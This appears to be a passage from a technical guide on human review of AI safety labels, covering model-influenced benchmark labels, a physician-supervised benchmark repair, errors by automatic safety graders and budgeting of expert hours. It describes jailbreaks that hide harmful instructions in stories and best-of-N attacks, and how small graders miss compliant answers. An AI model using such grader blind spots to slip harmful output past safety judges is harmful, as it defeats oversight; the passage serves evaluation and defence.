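*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tests whether language models can recognize unsafe conversations with Replika, an AI companion app. It contains 2,123 conversations from screenshots that users posted on Reddit, each labeled with one of eight kinds of harm or "no harm".

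Ren and colleagues had one trained annotator label every conversation independently. They then had 20 language models label the same conversations and took the most common answer for each. These answers agreed only moderately with the annotator's labels (kappa = 0.59). The annotator then reviewed the labels, using the models' answers as a reference, and produced the final version. Ren and colleagues used the final labels to score the same 20 models, whose accuracy ranged from 26% to about 86%.

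The models had therefore influenced the labels that determined their scores. The annotator may have corrected real mistakes but probably also adopted some of the models', as people did in the earlier experiments with suggested labels. Models that usually matched the majority label would benefit most. The paper doesn't give scores against the annotator's first labels, which would have shown how much the revision helped each model.

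Models also filtered the conversations before people reviewed them. Of 43,851 conversations, people reviewed only those that at least four of six screening models had flagged as unsafe. If the screening models all missed some subtle kind of manipulation, the test set wouldn't contain it, and the 20 models wouldn't lose points for missing it.

A second annotator who hadn't seen the models' answers could have settled the disagreements instead. Even with one annotator, publishing both sets of labels would let readers compare the scores.

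### A repair supervised by physicians

A medical benchmark offers a more careful example of a repair. MedCalc-Bench asks models to read a patient's notes and calculate a score, such as a patient's risk of a stroke. Its creators had GPT-4 extract the facts from each note, and then used scripts to calculate the answer. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked its 1,047 test questions in three stages:

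1. **Automated flags.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, looked for mistakes in each original answer and the steps behind it. It checked every answer five times, and the researchers flagged the 279 answers (26.6%) that at least four runs had called wrong. A physician looked at seven of these and agreed with all seven flags.
2. **Independent recomputation.** Gemini calculated each answer again from the notes and the question, without seeing the original answer. It could answer "N/A" if the notes lacked the necessary facts. Five runs agreed closely enough to produce a new answer for 887 questions.
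3. **Expert decisions.** Three physicians worked through 50 of the most disputed questions, one physician per question, without seeing either answer.

The new answers differed substantially from the originals on 220 questions and were "N/A" on 66 more. Some of the original errors came from misread notes, such as a hemoglobin value recorded as albumin. Others came from the scripts, one of which counted part of a coma score twice. An error in a script affects every question that uses it, so one correction can fix many labels. When a physician's decision exposed a recurring mistake by Gemini, the researchers also revised its other answers for that type of score.

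On the 50 disputed questions, the physicians agreed with 37 of the new answers and 10 of the original ones. The new answers are clearly better, but they were still wrong on about a quarter of these questions. The physicians never saw most of the other disputed questions and didn't check the roughly 600 on which the old and new answers agreed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the five runs used the same model, so a vote couldn't remove a consistent misreading of a scoring rule.

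Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions with the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher with the new ones. Part of this increase could come from mistakes the models share with Gemini, since Gemini produced most of the new labels.

The training results are stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 4,593 questions, rewarding correct answers. They judged correctness by the original labels for one copy and by recomputed labels for the other.

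| Labels used for training | Accuracy on 50 physician-labeled questions | Accuracy on 887 questions with new labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 38.4% | 62.6% |
| Recomputed | 51.9% | 71.4% |

The physicians' answers are independent of both sets of training labels, so Gemini's tendencies can't explain the 13.5-point difference in the first column. But the two sets of labels differed most on these questions, so the benefit would be smaller on a typical question. Accuracy was 28% before training, so training helped even with the original labels.

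A safety team could use the same three stages. Gemini could look up the published formula for a medical score, but a safety label depends on the team's policy, so the team would need to give the model the full policy in the second stage. The experts in the third stage would be the people who can decide what the policy means.

### Errors by automatic graders

Some safety tests have no stored labels for the answers they measure. For example, a team testing whether an assistant complies with disguised harmful requests has to label the responses of each new version. The team usually uses an automatic grader, whose errors have the same effect as wrong test labels.

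In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same responses as refusing, evading, complying or gibberish. On 900 responses from Gemma-3-12B, a grader based on Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference grader 78.0% of the time. But the Llama grader never used the label "comply", which the reference grader had given to 128 responses, so a team using the Llama grader would have concluded that every attack failed.

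The agreement rate hid this because the reference grader marked about 72% of the responses as refusals. Counting how often each grader uses each label would have exposed the problem, and it takes no human work.

Small graders tended to mark compliant answers as evasive. Many of the attacks asked for harmful information in the form of a story or a historical account, and the grading instructions listed fiction and educational overviews among the signs of evasion. The small graders seem to have reacted to the style and overlooked the harmful instructions inside the story. The eight graders' estimates of another model's compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

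The reference grader was also a language model, and it probably missed some harmful answers as well. Human labelers reviewed about 90 to 100 responses from each model and estimated compliance at 27.1% and 28.2%, while the reference grader estimated 16.5% and 14.9% on the same samples.

Unclear rules caused further differences. For example, it was unclear whether to label a response a refusal or an evasion when a user asked how to steal card data and the assistant explained how to protect it. Bin Safi settled this question and reconciled some other labels after one grader had finished, and the share of responses counted as something other than a refusal rose from 42.3% to 58.7%. The share counted as compliance barely changed. Publishing only one of these rates could therefore give a very different impression from publishing only the other.

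Graders can also flag harmless responses as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that a grader called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Nearly all of the responses came from attacks on four open-weight models. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four other safety graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

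Some attacks make false alarms much more likely. A best-of-N attack tries many variations of a request and keeps the response that a grader scores as most harmful. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The attacks in the study used up to 10,000 attempts per request.

The study's sample has the opposite limitation to HaloGuard's review. People labeled none of the responses that StrongREJECT had rated safe, so the study could correct attacks wrongly counted as successful but not find successful attacks that StrongREJECT had missed. The responses were also unusually difficult to grade, so the near-chance accuracy doesn't apply to ordinary responses.

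In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labeled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were responses on which the grader's five runs disagreed or for which it gave no verdict, but 80 were chosen at random from those on which all five runs agreed. The annotator disagreed with the grader on 17 of those 80, so even a unanimous verdict wasn't very reliable. Across the whole sample, the grader missed 31% of the attacks that the annotator considered successful. Replacing the grader's labels with the annotator's raised the attackers' measured success rates by up to six percentage points, but didn't change the study's conclusion about how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

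A grader's accuracy can also vary with the subject and the instructions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* reports that models were poor at recognizing unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognizing explicit violence. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four graders, most of them small, and found that their verdicts changed about as much after cosmetic changes to a policy's wording as after real changes to its rules. A team should therefore measure a grader's errors separately for each category, and grade old and new versions of an assistant with exactly the same instructions.

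### A procedure for corrections

A team can avoid most of these problems by following the same procedure whenever it corrects a test set:

1. Save the current version and every model's score on it.
2. Run several models and select every item on which at least one of them disagrees with the label. Add a random sample of the items on which they all agree with it.
3. Have two people label the selected items under the written policy, without seeing the old labels, the models' answers or the reason for selection.
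4. Let them choose "ambiguous". If they disagree or choose this label, ask the policy owner whether the policy can settle the case.
5. Publish the result as a new version, with the old label, the new label and the reason for each change.
6. Score all the models again, and report the results under both sets of labels.

HaloGuard's review lacked the random sample in the second step. Suppose a test set has 2,000 prompts, and five models all agree with the labels on 1,700 of them. The team relabels the 300 disputed prompts and a random 340 of the others. If two people each spend a minute on every prompt, this takes about 21 hours in total. If they find seven wrong labels among the 340, there are probably about 35 among the 1,700, and every model is currently scored as correct on all of them. When estimating the corrected scores, the team should count each of the seven as five errors, as in an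 audit. If several of the seven concern the same kind of prompt, it's worth checking all the prompts of that kind.

Model agreement shouldn't replace this sample. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* relabeled parts of nine safety datasets and accepted 20,133 labels because three models agreed on them. People judged only the remaining items, so they couldn't catch errors that all three models made.

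Items should be marked ambiguous only when the policy or the prompt doesn't settle the answer, not because the annotator rushed. The team can keep these items in the file, leave them out of the main score, and report separately how often each model flags them. Deleting them makes the test easier, and forcing them into one class rewards whichever model happens to guess the same way.

MedCalc-Bench shows why version numbers matter. Corrected versions began to appear in November 2025, but the release notes gave few details about how the labels had changed. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores that Anthropic published in January 2026 and concluded that Anthropic had probably used the original version. A reader who compared those scores with results from a later version could mistake the effect of the new labels for a difference between the models.

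*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a good way to handle errors in a test set, in this case one that measures whether models can identify the intended meaning of a word. Models flagged 363 suspicious labels, and people changed 211 of them. Each release of the test has a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change to its prompts, and the public ranking records the model version and test date for each score.

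Scores under both sets of labels also show whether the corrections affect the team's decision. If classifier A beats classifier B under both, the team can choose A even if some labels are still in dispute. If the order changes, someone should read the items that changed it. In the example with 50 locked-car questions, this would take less than an hour and show the team that its choice depended on a single rule.

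## Dividing a fixed budget of human hours

Experts who check 30 prompts an hour can review 3,000 prompts in 100 hours. Whether that is a good use of their time depends mostly on whether the team's policy has a gap, which the team doesn't know at the start.

In the million-prompt example without a gap, the labeler flagged 27,800 prompts, 9,800 of them wrongly, and missed 2,000 harmful prompts among the other 972,200. Experts would correct about 1,058 labels by checking 3,000 random flagged prompts, but only about 6 by checking 3,000 random unflagged ones. Judged by corrections alone, checking unflagged prompts would be better only if a miss mattered more than about 171 times as much as a false flag.

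With the gap, the labeler flags 57,500 prompts, and 30,000 of these are harmless questions like the one about the locked car. Reviewing 3,000 flagged prompts now corrects about 2,061 labels, about twice as many as without the gap, but about 1,565 of those corrections repeat the same decision. An expert who read only 50 flagged prompts would see about 26 of these questions in under two hours, and could write a ruling that corrects nearly all 30,000 labels.

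A mixed plan might put 20 hours into the policy, 20 into seed labels, 20 into reviewing flagged prompts and 40 into an audit. The table leaves out the few labels that experts would correct while making seeds and auditing.

| Use of 100 hours | Labels corrected without the gap | Labels corrected with the gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Review 3,000 flagged prompts | 1,058 | 2,061 |
| Review 3,000 unflagged prompts | 6 | 6 |
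| Mixed plan | 212 | 29,912 |

The mixed plan corrects about 850 fewer labels than reviewing flagged prompts if the policy is sound, and about 27,900 more if the policy has a gap. It therefore corrects more labels on average if the chance of a gap this large is above 3%. For a gap a tenth as large, the chance would have to be above 30%.

These numbers illustrate the choice and aren't evidence about real projects. They hold only if the experts notice the gap and the labeler follows the new clause. They also understate how well reviewing flagged prompts can work, because the reviewers in this example keep correcting locked-car questions one at a time. If reviewers could stop the queue and ask for a ruling, the team would get most of the benefit of the mixed plan.

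### When to change the split

The hours below are rough starting points for different situations.

| Situation | Policy | Seeds | Selected items | Audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New policy, ordinary traffic | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Stable policy | 5 | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Very rare harm | 20 | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| Very costly misses | 15 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Shifting traffic | 15 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| Weak labeler | 20 | 45 | 10 | 25 |

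Once a policy has been through several audits without new questions coming up, the team can treat it as stable and spend more time on individual items, provided a pilot shows that its reviewers correct more labels than they spoil. The pilot is needed because the routers that Shi and colleagues tested did slightly worse on average than people alone or the model alone, whichever was better.

Random samples contain hardly any examples of very rare harms. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares the human labels needed for a direct audit with those needed to measure an automatic judge's errors, but leaves out the time needed to find enough examples of each kind. For rare harms, that search would take most of the hours, so the team should spend those hours collecting or generating examples.

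When misses are very serious, the experts should look where misses are most likely. Reviewing only the most suspicious 5% of unflagged prompts, as in the audit example, would find about 86 misses instead of 6. This plan would then beat reviewing flagged prompts if a miss mattered only about 12 times as much as a false flag.

If traffic is shifting, one large audit soon goes out of date. The team could instead split the 60 hours into four audits of 450 prompts each, spread over the following months. If half of each sample came from flagged prompts, the team would probably notice a rise in the share of wrong flags from 35% to 50%.

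When the labeler is weak, the extra seed labels help the team choose a better model or prompt. They shouldn't go toward a large human-labeled training set, since Hakimi and colleagues usually got better classifiers from GPT-5.2's labels than from human labels, at a much lower cost.

### What one more review is worth

Decision theory can be used to estimate the value of a single review. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) starts from the principle that a reviewer's answer has value only if it could change what the system does.

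value of a review = expected cost of keeping the model's decision − expected cost of the best decision after hearing the reviewer

Both losses are averages over the answers the reviewer might give. If a miss counts as a loss of 10 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, the system should flag any prompt with more than a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being harmful. The table applies the formula to four invented prompts, assuming the reviewer is right 90% of the time.

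| Model's estimate of harm | Decision without review | Answer that might change it | Estimate after that answer | Value of the review |
|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 70% | Flag | "Harmless" | 21% | 0 |
| 40% | Flag | "Harmless" | 7% | 0.14 |
| 2% | Permit | "Harmful" | 16% | 0.08 |
| 0.5% | Permit | "Harmful" | 4% | 0 |

If one reviewer answers "harmless" for the prompt at 70%, the chance of harm is still 21%, so the system should still flag it. The simpler priority formula, which multiplies the chance of an error by its cost, would rank this prompt above the one at 2% because it doesn't account for reviewer error. Two independent answers of "harmless" would lower the estimate to about 3% and change the decision, so the prompt should get either two reviews or none.

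Shah and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays, using a classifier and five radiologists who each looked for five conditions. They gave one point for each correct decision and let a radiologist review 10% of the images. Choosing images by the estimated value of a review gained 0.088 points per image. Choosing those closest to the decision threshold gained 0.074, and choosing at random gained 0.039. When finding a disease was worth five points, the first two methods gained almost the same amount, 0.100 and 0.097.

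When correctly ruling out a disease was worth five points instead, no rule gained much. Shah and colleagues estimated that in 18 of the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition, no answer from the radiologist would change any decision. The higher threshold caused this, since the radiologists knew just as much as before.

A safety team can copy the threshold rule without predicting what its reviewers will say. But like other rules based on the model's confidence, it misses mistakes the model makes confidently. The formula also values each decision separately, so it leaves out the value of a review that leads to a new clause.

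### Experiments with limited human labels

No published study seems to have compared policy work, seed labels, selective review, audits and test-set repair under one budget. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) covers part of the problem. It divides a task and assigns each part to an expert or a cheaper annotator, counting the time an expert spends writing instructions. *A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling* (2026) describes a full loop with human scoring, but its experiments measure only the automatic labeling and the software that runs it.

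The most detailed budget comes from preference data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models, which score chatbot answers, on 26 million pairs of answers. People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and models handled the rest. In a test of one round of the process, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model.

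The information and tools the annotators had mattered even more. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the task and guidelines for judging each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, which let them use search engines and language models, increased it to 3.2. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, but Liu and colleagues don't appear to have held their hours constant, and looking things up takes time. Even so, the result is a good reason to prepare instructions and tools before paying for more labels.

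Their worked example divides $50,000 among the stages. It assumes $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a model label guided by human examples, and $0.01 for an automatic consistency check. Half the money buys 50,000 human labels, and the other half is supposed to buy 500,000 model labels and several million checks. The model labels alone would use up that half, and three million checks would cost another $30,000. The split is a rough suggestion, and the researchers didn't test it against other splits.

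Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report much larger savings in human labels. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels which of two answers is better for every pair in the dataset.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels, then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
3. People label pairs near the bottom of the ranking, where GPT-4o's mistakes tend to collect.
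4. The next reward model trains on several copies of each human label, along with the pairs the last reward model was most sure about.
5. The process repeats, and the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and each human label added 15.9 times as much accuracy as a label on a randomly chosen pair. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%, and each added 5.3 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair.

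Those ratios probably overstate the benefit of choosing which pairs to label. When Xu and colleagues neither duplicated the human labels nor dropped doubtful pairs, five rounds of targeted labeling on the first dataset ended at 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.7% for a version with no human labels. A few thousand corrections had almost no effect when the model's labels outnumbered them. As described, the comparison with random pairs used neither step, so much of the advantage may come from the training method. A team that pays for human corrections should check that training gives them enough weight to affect the model.

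Labeling in rounds also helped, by up to 4.2 percentage points over labeling everything at once. Smaller batches showed no clear further benefit, and Xu and colleagues recommend about two rounds.

In hybrid preference routing, a related approach, people label selected comparisons and a model labels the rest. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, ask whose preferences the human labels should cover. Their method picks the comparison with the largest expected improvement from a human label, giving extra weight to people whom the model represents badly and to groups the developer has chosen to favor. When people labeled 20% of comparisons, the trained models achieved 75–86% of the improvement that came from replacing all model labels with correct ones.

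That training experiment used simulated people, but a safety team could weight languages or kinds of harm in the same way. At one of the experiment's settings, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose labels score 0.7 out of 1 as for someone whose labels score 0.9. Similar weighting would give more review time to Hindi prompts if the labeler handled them worse than English ones.

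Results on relabeling are more modest. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared three ways to use 12,000 human labels. For detecting offensive statements, average accuracy was 81.5% with 12,000 items labeled once and 80.4% with 4,000 items labeled three times. Labeling 10,000 items once and then adding two more labels to the 1,000 most suspicious gave 81.6%. Labeling every training item three times did worst on every task tested.

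Relabeling seems to matter more when a model has chosen the items. In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) set aside 20% of a labeling budget to relabel randomly chosen items. This visibly helped when a model had selected informative items for labeling, but made little difference when the items had been selected at random. Their theory treats repeated answers from the same annotator as independent, which wouldn't be true of someone who had misread the policy.

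Writing rules is not always a better use of time than labeling. An older experiment, *Rule Writing or Annotation*, gave people equal time either to write rules for finding noun phrases or to label sentences for training. The labels produced better systems for at least the first two and a half hours, and the quality of the rules varied widely between writers. Those rules had to work as programs, whereas an LLM labeler can apply a clause written in ordinary English. But the quality of clauses could easily vary between writers too, which is another reason to test each one.

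### The order of the work

The mixed plan's hours would fit the following sequence:

1. **Small first audit (5 hours).** Have the model label a pilot set of about 50,000 prompts, then have experts label 75 random flagged prompts and 75 random unflagged ones without seeing the model's answers.
2. **Policy repair (20 hours).** Group the errors by cause, take open questions to the policy owner, and save each decided case as a test.
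3. **Seed labels (20 hours).** Label about 600 items under the repaired policy, and use them to choose the labeler, its instructions and its cutoff.
4. **Relabeling.** Run the labeler on the whole collection, including the pilot prompts.
5. **Selected review (20 hours).** Check about 600 items near the threshold or with costly possible errors.
6. **Fresh audit (35 hours).** Draw about 1,050 new random prompts, with separate samples of flagged and unflagged ones.

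With the policy gap, the first audit would correct about 50 labels, about half as many as five hours spent only on flagged prompts would. The audit should still come first because its results show how to use the other 95 hours. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) makes the general point that choosing the most benefit per unit of effort at each step doesn't always give the best result over several steps.

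Policy repair comes before the seeds and the selected review because a new clause can make earlier human labels wrong. The final audit has to use new prompts because the team wrote its clauses with the old ones in mind. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) warns that refining guidelines can make labels worse in unexpected places, and that there is no standard way to check the guidelines. For example, a clause that permits questions about opening a car could lead the labeler to permit a question about how to open a stranger's car without being noticed.

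The final audit should also put more reviews where the model is less reliable. The design from Kim that needs 94 reviews would need 195 if most of the reviews went where the model is already reliable.

If 800 of the 1,050 prompts are unflagged, the experts will probably find only one or two misses among them. That is too few for a precise estimate of recall, so a team that needs one has to add hours.

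### When to stop

A team can stop revising the policy when two consecutive batches of 50 random flagged prompts raise no new questions. By the rule of three, any remaining gap then probably affects less than about 3% of flagged prompts. To find gaps that lead the labeler to miss harm, the team needs to check suspicious unflagged prompts separately.

Seed labeling can end when another 100 labels no longer change the choice of labeler or cutoff. For selected review, the team should compare the errors corrected per hour, weighted by how much each error matters, with those from random items in the same queue. If the selected items do no better than the random ones, the selection rule isn't helping. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for automatic filtering, stopping when another million pairs add less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the average benchmark score.

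For audits, the team should fix the sample size and the highest acceptable error rate before looking at any results, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the dataset seem better than it is. If the whole confidence interval for the error rate is below the limit, the team can release the dataset. If the interval includes the limit, the team needs to enlarge the sample in a second stage planned in advance. If the whole interval is above the limit, the team should look for a common cause of the errors before correcting labels one by one.

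Someone judging a finished dataset should ask the team for these records:

- every version of the policy, with the cases that led to each change
- the hours and number of items at each stage, including items that experts skipped
- the rule that selected each item for review, and the selection probabilities for the audit
- the model's label, each person's first label and the final label, with a note of what the person could see
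- the exact labeler version, instructions and cutoff for each run
- the audit plan, with its date, and the error counts for each kind of harm and language
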